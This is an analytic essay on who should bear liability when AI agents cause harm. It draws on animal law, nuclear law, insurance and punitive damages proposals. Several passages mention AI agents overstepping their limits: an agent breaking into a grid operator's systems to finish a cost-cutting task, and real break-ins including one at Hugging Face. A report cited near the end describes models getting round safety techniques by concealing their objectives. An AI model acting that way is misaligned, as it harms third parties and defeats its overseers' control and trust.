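After an AI agent does harm, it may take time to find out whose it was. When Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems, even OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. And once the agent's origin is clear, there may be five parties to choose from:

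| Party | What it controls | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | The model's training and built-in safeguards | Breeder of an animal, or manufacturer of a reactor |
| **Cloud host** | The computers, which it can switch off | Owner of land where someone else keeps a horse |
| **Company that adapts the model** | Extra training, instructions and tools | Trainer who teaches a dog to attack or to behave |
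| **Deployer** | Where the agent works and what it can reach | Keeper of an animal, or operator of a nuclear plant |
| **User** | The task of the moment | Person holding the leash |

Suppose a start-up adapts a developer's model into an agent that buys electricity for factories. The start-up runs the agent on a cloud company's computers and sells the service to a factory, whose manager tells the agent to cut the power bill. The agent breaks into the grid operator's systems to get a better price and blacks out a city.

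Under the model bill that Tsalidis wrote for the Future of Life Institute, only frontier developers would be strictly liable. If several had contributed to the model, they would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect all their damages from any one of them, and that company would then have to recover the others' shares. A passive investor would not count as a developer, but a parent company that managed the developer's AI work from day to day would, much as the head of a household is responsible for a dog that a child owns.

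The bill would exempt the start-up, the cloud company, the factory and the manager from strict liability, but not from negligence law. The developer could not use a contract to pass its liability to another firm, because the bill would void any clause requiring that firm to reimburse the developer for damages. The Future of Life Institute complains that AI companies use such clauses to shift liability to small firms that have little ability to test or fix the model.

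This reverses nuclear channelling, which protects the reactor's manufacturer and makes the operator pay. The reversal is reasonable when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because the developer can watch the model and switch it off. It is less reasonable if the start-up caused the blackout by removing a safeguard, which can take only a little extra training. The start-up would still be exempt, because it has never done a training run above the bill's threshold. The victims could sue it for negligence, but only the developer would be liable without proof of fault.

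Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, would put more of the responsibility on users. He is concerned with criminal law and with agents that hire people to do physical jobs. Agents already do this on a small scale. One advertised on a website for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a man at a club in Barcelona. If an agent hired a courier to move stolen goods, perhaps nobody would be guilty, because the courier might not know the goods were stolen, the user might have asked for something legal, and the agent cannot have criminal intent.

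To close this gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users, and for the people their agents hire, when the risk is common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards would be a separate offence. Developers would be responsible for harm to the public and for systemic risks. In the blackout case, the factory manager's liability would therefore depend on whether people generally know that agents sometimes break into systems to finish a task.

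That comes close to making the user the agent's keeper, which has some justification, since she chose to use the agent and gave it the job. But a tiger's keeper can see that the animal is a tiger, while the manager bought a product advertised as a way to save money on electricity and cannot examine it.

Largely for this reason, Pearson, in *Whodunit?* (2026), thinks an AI's user should not be treated like the owner of a dangerous animal. An elderly blogger may not notice that a chatbot has made up a scandal, whereas almost anyone can recognise an aggressive dog. Pearson also doubts that the developer counts as the owner, because pet owners control their dogs far more directly than developers control programs that strangers are using.

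He proposes a "negligence shield", under which users would be liable for harm done by an AI system only if they had been at least reckless. The shield would not protect users who had technical expertise in AI, had already seen the same model cause similar harm, or had chosen a model obviously designed to be dangerous. Liability for a user's careless mistakes would pass to the developer, or to the company that marketed the model if that was a different company. The start-up would therefore pay for the blackout, and the manager probably would not.

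The shield suits a pensioner or a factory manager well, and the exception for expertise should stop a bank with its own AI department from using it. But Pearson would also let companies defeat the shield by making new users take a tutorial on the model's dangers. Every company would add one, and most people would click through it without learning much. Companies could then shift liability back onto their customers, which the institute's bill tries to stop them from doing by contract.

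Other proposals spread liability along the chain. The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would allow joint and several liability across the chain. The institute thus wants only developers to be strictly liable for catastrophes, but a wider group to be liable for defective products. A Senate draft summarised by Barnes & Thornburg would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

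The AI LEAD Act, the 2025 Senate bill that would treat AI systems as products, has more detailed rules. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a deployer could also be held liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer was solvent and available, the deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

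This seems the best of the arrangements for victims, who would not lose their case because the developer had gone bankrupt or was based abroad. It would also give the start-up a reason to care whose model it used, since if it chose a cheap model from a company that no court could reach, it would take on all of that company's liability. It would be somewhat unfair, though, because a deployer might have to pay for harm that was mostly the developer's fault.

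Dividing the cost fairly also requires evidence of who did what. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that secrecy about safety measures and testing makes it hard to establish liability. They propose fuller safety records for frontier AI, drawing on the rules for nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. In the blackout case, such records might show whether the developer had tested the model for break-ins and whether the start-up had changed it afterwards.

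### Abandoned agents and Florida's pythons

The Burmese pythons of the Florida Everglades are an example of what can happen when owners release dangerous animals and nobody can trace the owners. *Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025) uses them as a model for abandoned machines that run on AI, such as driverless taxis, delivery robots and military equipment. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first snakes, perhaps only a few, before 1985. The pythons bred and preyed on the native wildlife. Raccoon and opossum numbers have fallen by 99 per cent, according to research that Stone and Stone cite, and rabbits have almost disappeared.

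In principle, whoever released a python is responsible for it. In practice, nobody knows who released the first ones, and no pet owner could pay for the damage to the Everglades. Stone and Stone expect the same trouble with abandoned AI. Their proposals therefore concentrate on what the government can do before a release and after the owner has vanished:

- Before a release, it could license the people who design, produce and own high-risk machines, tag each machine and require an off switch.
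- It could make releasing a machine without control a crime.
- Afterwards, it could pay hunters to find and disable abandoned machines, as Florida pays people to catch pythons.

Tagging is the most useful idea for software, because an agent that carried its owner's name would have been easier for Hugging Face to trace. A criminal could remove the tag, but most abandoned agents will probably belong to people who were merely careless. Florida also lets owners hand in exotic pets without penalty, which gives them an alternative to releasing the animals into the wild. A failing company could similarly hand its agents' passwords and accounts to a regulator, which would shut the agents down.

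The comparison with pythons fits robots better than software, because an abandoned robot is a single object that someone can pick up, while a program can copy itself much faster than a snake can breed. However, most agents need a computer that somebody pays for, unlike a python, which can feed itself. The cloud host is therefore often the last company able to stop an agent whose owner has gone.

The rules on animals suggest a sensible way to treat such a host. Like a landowner with someone else's horse in the paddock, the host should not be strictly liable merely because the agent runs on its computers, but it could be negligent if it ignored a warning. If it froze an abandoned agent to prevent harm, it should be treated like someone who catches a stray dog. But if it took over the agent and sold the agent's services, it should become the keeper.

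### Publishing a model's parameters

Open-weight models are the hardest case because nobody can recall the copies. Ordinary product liability may not cover their release, which Ramakrishnan discusses in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* among the limits on that law's scope.

Publishing a model might be like giving away a dog. The new owner becomes the dog's keeper, and the old owner is normally no longer strictly liable for what it does. Under the same rule, everyone who downloaded a model would be the keeper of their own copy, and the developer would be responsible only for the copies it ran itself. Developers would like this rule, but governments don't apply it to everything dangerous. A hospital may lawfully give its caesium only to a licensed recipient, not to anyone who wants it.

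Releasing a model for download might also be like abandoning an animal, since the developer gives up control without arranging for anyone to take over. The English rule would do little for victims here, because it keeps the old keeper liable only until someone else takes possession, and people start downloading a popular model within minutes of its release.

Or the developer might be like a breeder, because other companies use its model to produce altered versions that inherit most of its abilities. A dog breeder does not remain the keeper of the puppies he sells or of their offspring, although he might be negligent if he knowingly sold a vicious animal without warning the buyer. For big cats, Congress avoided the problem by banning private owners from breeding them.

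Tsalidis's bill would go further than any of these rules. A developer that published a model would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm during the next five years, including harm caused by models others derived from it. If a developer published a model in January 2027 and criminals used an altered version to disable a power grid in 2030, the developer would have to pay, but victims of the same attack in 2033 would probably have to rely on other law.

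The bill gives no reason for choosing five years. A published model does not decay as caesium does, and people may find dangerous new uses for it long afterwards. But by then defenders would have had five years to prepare, and newer models would probably have overtaken the model. The original Vienna Convention set a much longer limit for stolen, lost or abandoned nuclear material, letting victims claim for accidents up to twenty years after the material went missing.

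The bill also seems to impose less liability for publishing a model than for keeping it private. A developer that ran its model only on its own computers would be liable for all the catastrophic harm the model caused, foreseeable or not, with no five-year limit. A company worried about its liability in 2040 might therefore decide to publish. A victim's lawyer could argue that the general rule also applies to published models, and a legislature should settle the question in the bill's text. It should also define the "high-capability" models that the open-weight section covers, since the bill defines only frontier models.

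A more basic objection is that strict liability would end open release of the strongest models. A developer that gives a model away earns little from it directly, cannot see what people do with it and cannot correct a mistake. If the developer also had to pay for the damage when a stranger used the model in an attack, it would be foolish to release it, and the researchers and small companies that value such models would lose access to them.

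Supporters can reply that the rule applies only to catastrophes and that, as with licensing, most open-weight models would fall below the threshold. Developers could also address the risk before publishing by testing how easily others can remove the safeguards, leaving dangerous biological information out of the training data, or waiting until defenders had used the model to find and repair weaknesses. If a developer still saw a serious chance that liability for a catastrophe would ruin it, most people would want it not to publish the model.

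The reply is convincing about models that are clearly dangerous, but less convincing about models whose danger is less clear. Strict liability can stop a useful model when most of the benefit goes to people other than its developer, and this problem is worst when the developer gives the model away.

One compromise would be to release the strongest models only to named recipients. A university or security firm could receive the parameters after a check on its staff and computers, and would become the keeper of its copy. Researchers could still study the model's internals, and investigators would have a list of recipients to question if an unauthorized person obtained a copy. This would not be open release in the usual sense, and hobbyists and most small companies would not get access.

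These rules would have little effect on a foreign developer with no money or staff in the country where the harm occurred. Victims would need someone closer to sue, and under the AI LEAD Act that could be the deployer. An American company that ran a foreign open-weight model would then be treated much like someone who imports a tiger and has to pay for the injuries it causes, without being able to recover the money from the breeder.

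## Making sure the owner can pay

A court can order a tiger's owner to pay for all the harm the animal causes, but it cannot collect more than he owns. Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if he is too poor to pay the damages he may owe. His victims go without compensation, and he has less reason to prevent accidents because he would not bear their full cost.

### Harm an owner can afford to ignore

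*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that an owner treats any liability larger than his assets as if it equaled them. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether he is liable for $30,000 of harm or $100,000.

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 billion. Its new model has a 1 per cent chance of doing $20 billion of harm to strangers, and the company could remove that risk by spending $50 million on safeguards. The safeguards would prevent $200 million of harm on average, four times what they cost. But the company can't lose more than the $1 billion it has, so even under strict liability the safeguards would save it only $10 million in expected damages, and it would not buy them.

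In symbols, a company with assets y that might cause harm L chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise:

x + p(x) × min(y, L)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the company spends more. Society would be better off if the company minimised x + p(x) × L. In the example, the company would have to be worth at least $5 billion for the $50 million to be worth spending.

Limited assets also encourage companies to take up dangerous activities they should avoid. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because the company can lose only its $100 million.

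Strict liability can even make a poor company less careful than negligence would. Suppose some cheaper safeguards cost $6 million and halve the risk. Under strict liability, they save the company only $5 million in expected damages, so it doesn't buy them. Under negligence, a company that buys them has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so they save it the full $10 million and are worth buying. Anyone who wants strict liability for AI therefore needs to make sure developers can pay.

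A company in this position won't buy enough insurance by choice, so legislators have to make it compulsory. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover would be $200 million, and $190 million of that would pay for harm the company could otherwise leave its victims to bear.

Compulsory insurance makes the company safer only if the insurer can check its safeguards. The insurer will then charge $200 million without safeguards and almost nothing with them, so the company will spend the $50 million on them. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the company will be less careful than if it had no insurance, because it no longer risks even its own $1 billion.

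A legislator could instead require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that such a rule may exclude some companies that should be allowed to take part. The company in the example would need $20 billion in assets, even if it could easily afford the $200 million of harm it causes on average.

The AI bills include two other remedies. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make some parent companies liable, which helps when a firm has put its dangerous business in a subsidiary with few assets. Executives could face prison under Hawley and Murphy's bill, which also deters people who have no money to pay damages.

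### What the keepers of animals and sources must set aside

Britain's Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 requires licensed keepers to have insurance but sets no minimum sum, and the council decides whether the policy is good enough. Most dog owners in Britain need no insurance, but anyone with permission to keep a banned XL Bully must have it.

Texas requires owners of tigers and of dogs officially found dangerous to have at least $100,000 of cover. It is strange to require the same amount for both animals, and $100,000 might not pay the hospital bills of one badly mauled person. Insurance rules also fail to reach keepers who never apply for a licence, who may be the majority of keepers in Britain.

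The NRC requires holders of radioactive materials to provide financial assurance, which is money or a guarantee set aside in advance. Under 10 CFR 30.35 (eCFR, *Financial assurance and recordkeeping for decommissioning*), this must cover the cost of decommissioning, which is making a site safe once the holder has finished with it. Depending on the quantity and form of the material, the holder must guarantee a fixed sum of $113,000, $225,000 or $1,125,000, or estimate the real cost and guarantee that.

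The holder can put cash in a trust, buy a bond or insurance, or in some cases rely on its own or its parent company's finances. The rules for bonds and insurance are well designed because they make the money available even if the holder is going bankrupt and has stopped responding to letters. The issuer must give 90 days' notice before it cancels the cover. If the holder then fails to find an acceptable replacement within 30 days, the issuer must pay the full amount into a trust before the cover ends.

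The rule leaves out most of the sources in this comparison. A holder of sealed caesium-137 needs a guarantee only above 100,000 curies (3,700 TBq), about 73 times the activity of the Goiânia source. Many holders of Category 1 to 3 sources therefore set nothing aside, and taxpayers bear some of the cost of disposal, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Disposition of Category 1–3 Byproduct Material* (2025). A hospital that has to pay for disposal out of its current budget also has a reason to leave an old source in storage.

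In the same document, NRC staff recommended fixed guarantees for common devices and individual plans for complicated cases. They estimated the cost at about $44 million over 15 years. Staff had first asked for permission to write such a rule in 2016, and the commissioners granted it in December 2021.

Even a complete version of this rule would not help an injured person, because the holder can use the money only for decommissioning. Someone injured by a radioactive source that a hospital lost has to rely on the hospital's ordinary insurance and assets.

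### The system for nuclear reactors

Congress dealt with compensation for reactor accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, must give up most of its legal defences. In return, the Act limits how much the industry can owe. It does not cover the hospitals and factories that hold ordinary source licences.

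The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for large reactors:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Site insurance** | Private insurers | Up to $500 million |
| **Charge after the accident** | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158.0 million per reactor | Up to $15.0 billion |
| **5 per cent surcharge** | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
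| **Anything above about $16.3 billion** | Congress decides | No set amount or source of money |

No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. This cap protects owners from a sudden bill, but collecting the full amount after a very large accident could take more than six years.

Insurance for an average site cost about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The largest test of this insurance so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American accident has yet used up the first layer of coverage.

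Critics call the cap a subsidy because it lowers the industry's insurance costs and limits what it owes after the worst accidents. They point to Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors released radiation and damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that the system gives victims an assured source of money, possibly faster than ordinary lawsuits would, and has cost taxpayers little.

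Both sides have a point, but the cap can still be a subsidy despite its low cost so far, because a promise to limit someone's losses is valuable even if he never uses it. The cap also creates a judgment-proof problem by law, since an owner has no financial reason to worry about harm to the public above that limit.

Because the charge falls on all reactors, a careless owner who caused a $10 billion accident would pay no more per reactor than a careful one. However, he would also lose a reactor worth billions, and the shared charge gives the other owners a reason to watch him. In the year of the Three Mile Island accident, American reactor owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

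### Insurance for AI companies

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains the warning that outraged Solove, about a catastrophe too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Without that expertise, an insurer can't judge a developer's precautions and reward them with a lower premium.

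Anthropic also said that its existing insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Insurance has already covered only part of one large loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the company has promised to cover some other parties' losses with no upper limit. Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to mention every risk they can think of, so the warning is not a forecast. But nobody has ever priced a policy for an AI catastrophe, so it would be hard for anyone to show that the warning is wrong.

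Insurers were already moving to exclude much smaller AI risks. By late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had reportedly asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The policy a small business relies on for accidents may therefore no longer cover its AI agent.

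Other insurers saw AI as a new market. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. This is close to the arrangement Shavell's argument supports, because the insurer looks at the precautions before it sets the price.

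These policies are much better suited to a chatbot misquoting a price than to a disaster. Insurers can pay for house fires because fires rarely destroy many houses at once. But if thousands of companies use the same model, one fault could harm all their customers on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from a single AI provider's mistake.

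The largest developers can pay for a lot of harm without insurance. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is enough to pay for the example's $20 billion accident six times over, so the prospect of damages should have a real effect on its decisions. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and after a disaster its suppliers might claim the same money as its victims. The example better fits a start-up that uses someone else's model on a power grid.

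*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), which predates these warnings, proposed a version of the nuclear system for AI. The developer alone would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to buy insurance. Trout expects the insurers to act partly as regulators by studying how disasters might happen, monitoring developers, advising them on prevention and lobbying for stricter rules.

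The nuclear industry gives this some support, since insurers and other reactor owners take an interest in how a plant is run. Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, although they accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Insurers can study decades of reactor operation, but they have only a few years of records for frontier models, mostly from models that nobody uses any more.

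A shared pool for AI companies would also be much smaller than the one for reactors. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. If each had to pay the same $158 million as a reactor, they would raise $948 million, less than the $1 billion threshold for catastrophe in several of the AI bills. To match the $15 billion from the reactors, each would owe $2.5 billion. They could afford that, but they are direct competitors, and a careful company would resent paying for a reckless one. The best thing about a pool may be that it would also give the careful company a good reason to demand inspections of the reckless one.

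The government could act as the insurer of last resort for losses too large for any pool to cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how nuclear law combines private cover, public cover and a government backstop. It identifies two difficulties in copying this for AI: insurers and developers might argue about what counts as an "AI incident", and someone would have to decide how much cover each kind of incident needs. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the first difficulty, because California officials could not fit it into the state's definition of a critical incident.

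A government backstop would compensate victims, but it would not make developers more careful, and a free one would encourage them to take more risk. The government should at least charge developers for it, and charge more for models that do badly in safety tests.

### Weil's answer: pay for the disaster that nearly happened

Insurance and pools don't help if a disaster is so large that nobody could pay for it or no court is left to award damages. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, when an AI system does a smaller harm that shows how close a much larger one was. The developer would pay compensation for the small harm, plus punitive damages for the risk of the large one. Courts normally award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to punish malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them here without such conduct.

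The rule can be written as:

D = e × U / p

D is the punitive award, p is the chance of the smaller harm, and U is the expected harm from the uninsurable disaster as of the model's release. The award has to be larger when p is small, because the developer will rarely have to pay it. The last term, e, measures how closely the two risks are linked. It is 1 if precautions that cut the risk of the smaller harm by 10 per cent would also cut the risk of disaster by 10 per cent, and 0 if they would not reduce the risk of disaster at all, in which case the developer owes only compensation.

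Suppose nobody will insure the earlier $1 billion company. It could pay $1 billion of the $20 billion harm, leaving $19 billion uninsurable. With a 1 per cent chance of that harm, U is $190 million. The same flaw creates a 25 per cent chance that the model will first break into a stranger's network and do $2 million of damage. The $50 million safeguards would prevent both harms, so e is 1. The punitive award for the break-in is $190 million divided by 0.25, or $760 million.

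Before releasing the model, the company now faces a 25 per cent chance of paying $760 million, an expected cost of $190 million. Adding the $10 million it already expected to lose in a disaster brings the total to $200 million, which equals the full expected harm, so the company buys the safeguards.

A court would have trouble finding the numbers for this calculation. If the jury believed that the chance of disaster had been 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the award would fall to $76 million, and at 10 per cent it would be $7.6 billion. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than that. The best evidence would often be the developer's own estimates, so developers might avoid making any.

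The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, the guarantee of fair legal procedure. The award in the example is 380 times the compensation. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the court upheld an award of 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in 2007 the court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone at risk from an AI disaster is outside the lawsuit. A statute setting out the formula would give developers fair warning, but a state legislature couldn't guarantee that courts would uphold the award.

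Some practical problems are easier to solve. California and New York do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so a legislature that wanted insurance to cover these awards would have to make an exception. The network's owner would also receive $762 million for $2 million of damage, but a state could put part of the award into a fund for victims of later AI accidents. Oregon already takes a similar share, 70 per cent of punitive awards, for public purposes.

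The most serious weakness is that a disaster may happen without a smaller harm coming first. A punitive award can't take more than the company has either. If the chance of the break-in in the example were only 2 per cent, the formula would give an award of $9.5 billion, but the company would still have only $1 billion to lose. Its expected payments would be about $30 million, and it would skip the safeguards. The rule would lead the company to adopt them only if the break-in were at least four times as likely as the disaster.

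Weil's rule therefore looks most useful for agents that break into computers, since they had done this several times by the autumn of 2026 without causing a catastrophe. It would help much less with a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, because the first incident might be the disaster. It would also fail with a model that behaved well until it could do great damage. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

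### Four questions for choosing between liability and regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, also suggests four factors for deciding how much to rely on liability and how much on regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay, whether he might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run. Liability works well if the owner knows more than the government, can pay and is easy to sue. It is usually cheaper too, because courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while a regulator has to check everyone.

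| | Who knows the risk? | Could the owner pay? | Could he escape a lawsuit? | Which is cheaper to run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Radioactive source** | The regulator, in most cases | Often not: one leak cost $156 million | Yes, if the source is lost or cancer appears years later | Licensing is affordable, because the devices are familiar |
| **Dog** | The owner | Usually, through home insurance | Sometimes, if the dog is a stray | Liability, because there are millions of dogs |
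| **Tiger** | Both know that tigers are dangerous, but the keeper knows the cage | Often not, if someone dies | Rarely, because few people own tigers | Licensing is affordable if there are few keepers |
| **Frontier model** | The developer knows more, but nobody knows the worst case | Yes for most harm, no for a catastrophe | Yes, if nobody can trace the agent or copy | Licensing a few developers is cheap, but checking every user is not |

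Liability mostly works for dogs, so most places let people keep one without an inspection and make them pay if it bites. It works less well for radioactive sources. By the time doctors diagnose a cancer, the patient may be unable to show that a source caused it, and the company that lost the source may no longer exist. Because liability alone would protect people poorly, governments license holders before they acquire a source.

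The choice between liability and regulation is closer for a tiger than it seems. The keeper is easy to find and knows the state of the cage latch better than any council officer, but he probably can't pay the damages if the tiger kills someone. A licence with compulsory insurance solves part of that problem, and a ban solves more of it.

The case for relying on liability is mixed for frontier models because they can do both small and enormous harm. When an agent deletes a database, the developer knows more than the government and can easily pay, so liability should work if the victim can find out whose agent it was. For a catastrophe, even the richest developer may be unable to pay, and fear of a lawsuit is too weak to rely on. A regulator could examine every frontier developer because there are few of them, but not every business that uses an agent.

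These answers point to using both tools. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) reaches the same result with a mathematical model. A regulator doesn't know each company's risks, so any standard it sets will be too loose for some. Liability gives those companies a reason to do more than the standard requires. That incentive weakens when a company might escape a lawsuit or run out of money, but the standard still applies. If a regulator had known about the $50 million safeguards, it could have made them a condition of the company's licence, whatever the company was worth.

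## What the record shows about whether these rules reduce harm

In arguing for combining liability with regulation, Shavell predicts how owners will respond to costs but doesn't prove that they respond that way. Researchers have looked for evidence in records of dog bites and chemical spills, which happen often enough to analyze statistically. The results are mixed, and they are easy to misread because governments tend to adopt strict rules where accidents are already common, and strict rules often lead people to report more of the accidents that happen.

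### Breed bans and dog bites

In 2010 Denmark banned people from breeding, importing or newly acquiring 13 breeds of dog. Owners of pit bulls and tosas had to have them put down. Owners of the other breeds could keep their dogs but had to muzzle and leash them in public. *The effect of breed-specific dog legislation on hospital treated dog bites* (Nilson, Damsager and colleagues, 2018) looked for an effect in the 2,622 bites that Odense University Hospital's emergency department treated between January 2002 and June 2015.

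Bites fell by 15 per cent, from an average of 103 every six months before the law to 87 after it. But most of the fall was in homes and other private places, where the muzzle rule did not apply, and bites may have been falling already. When Nilson and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward, they estimated that the law had cut bites in private places by 8 per cent and raised them in public places by 22 per cent, though chance could easily explain both figures.

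The researchers concluded that the ban on certain dog breeds seemed to have no effect, which goes further than their data allow. Their estimate for bites in private places ranged from a 49 per cent fall to a 56 per cent rise. They calculated that detecting a 10 per cent fall would take between 20 and 54 years of records. They also had no city without a ban for comparison, and the hospital did not record the dogs' breeds.

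A ban on some dog breeds cannot prevent many bites if those breeds cause few of them. If they cause 5 per cent, even a perfect ban would cut bites by at most 5 per cent, and by less if some owners bought another large dog instead. The ban might still save lives if those breeds caused a larger share of deaths, but a count of bites would not show that.

Wyker and Gupta (2024), in *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities*, matched towns that had breed laws with similar towns that did not. The table sets their result beside three older studies:

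| Place and rule | What researchers compared | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ireland:** muzzles and leads for listed breeds from 1998 | Hospital admissions, 1998 to 2013 | Admissions rose | No comparison area |
| **Catalonia:** stricter ownership rules from 1999 and 2002 | Hospital admissions, 1997–99 and 2006–08 | Fell 38 per cent, from 1.80 to 1.11 per 100,000 people a year | No comparison area, and several rules changed together |
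| **Manitoba:** pit bull bans in 16 districts | Hospital admissions before and after the bans, 1984 to 2006 | Fell 18 per cent, from 3.47 to 2.84 per 100,000 people a year | Other things changed over 22 years |
| **Missouri:** town breed laws | Emergency visits, 2010 to 2015 | No link with breed laws | Did not follow towns before and after they adopted a law |

Wyker and Gupta work for the ASPCA, an animal charity that opposes breed laws, but their matching method is reasonable. The Manitoba researchers also compared Winnipeg, which banned pit bulls in 1990, with Brandon, a city that did not. Winnipeg's admission rate was 29 per cent above Brandon's before the ban and 10 per cent above it afterwards. This is the best evidence that a breed ban can work, but it comes from only two cities.

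Catalonia's rules are the closest of the four to a licensing regime. Spanish law required owners of listed dogs to have a licence and liability insurance and to use a muzzle and lead. However, a 2007 study of neighbouring Aragon, where the same national law applied, found that it had little effect.

The Irish rules are based on the assumption that bites from the listed breeds are worse. Creedon and Ó’Súilleabháin (2017), in *Dog bite injuries to humans and the use of breed-specific legislation*, surveyed people about 140 bites and found no significant difference between listed and unlisted breeds in the medical treatment victims needed. The respondents answered an advertisement, so they may not be typical of bite victims.

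Few studies separate the effect of enforcement from that of the rules themselves. In 2013 Nicola Clarke and David Fraser compared 36 Canadian municipalities and found no difference in reported bites between those with and without breed laws. Municipalities that issued more tickets to owners who broke the dog rules had fewer bites. Towns that can afford more enforcement may differ in other ways, but the result fits the common-sense view that an unenforced leash law does little. There is much less research on strict liability for bites, although American states differ enough on it to allow a comparison.

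### England after the XL Bully ban

Dog attacks killed 16 people in 2023, up from single figures in earlier years, and ministers banned the XL Bully at the end of that year. If deaths fall after an unusually bad year, part of the fall would probably have happened without the ban.

Injury figures so far show no sign of a large overall benefit from the XL Bully ban. *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement*, a 2026 review, reports that police in England and Wales recorded 30,539 offences in 2023 in which a dog injured a person or an assistance dog. Tierwelt's *Hundebisse* (2026) reported in November that bite injuries in England were growing faster than the number of dogs. XL Bullies were always a small minority of dogs, so the ban may still have prevented some of the worst attacks without much changing the total.

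The Tierwelt article described a British taskforce's 20 new recommendations, mainly on responsible ownership, better data and education. *Targeting XL Bully won’t solve dog aggression, new study warns* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that Lisa Sparkes, a criminology lecturer at Bangor University, also wants the law to focus on owners instead of breeds. The government has moved some way beyond breed-based rules. *UK Bans Children Under 12 From Being Alone With 'Dangerous' Dogs* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a rule that applies inside the home, which is sensible because 72 per cent of the Odense bites happened in private places.

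Court case counts are a worse guide to harm than injury counts. Scottish Legal News' *Dangerous dog cases reported at Dundee rise 438 per cent* reports eight charges in 2021 and says the increase sped up after Scotland restricted XL Bullies. But the restrictions made it an offence to keep an XL Bully without permission, so prosecutors could receive a case about a dog that had never bitten anyone.

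### Lost and stolen radioactive sources

New rules can also change the number of reported incidents involving radioactive sources. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*, the number of incidents governments reported to the IAEA rose for roughly 15 years after 1993 and has fluctuated around 180 a year since 2007. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that control worsened until 2007 and has hardly improved since.

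But the number of reports depends on two things:

reports = losses × share of losses that someone finds and reports

Suppose a country loses 100 radioactive sources a year and finds and reports half of them. It then tightens its licensing and loses only 70 a year, while its scrapyards install radiation detectors and the share it finds and reports rises to 90 per cent. Reports rise by 26 per cent, from 50 to 63, even though losses fall by 30 per cent.

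Something like this may explain part of the early rise in the IAEA's figures. In 2024 the agency received more reports of contaminated goods, such as used pipes. According to the IAEA, its director of nuclear security, Elena Buglova, said the increase showed that some countries struggled to prevent illegal disposal, but also that detection was working.

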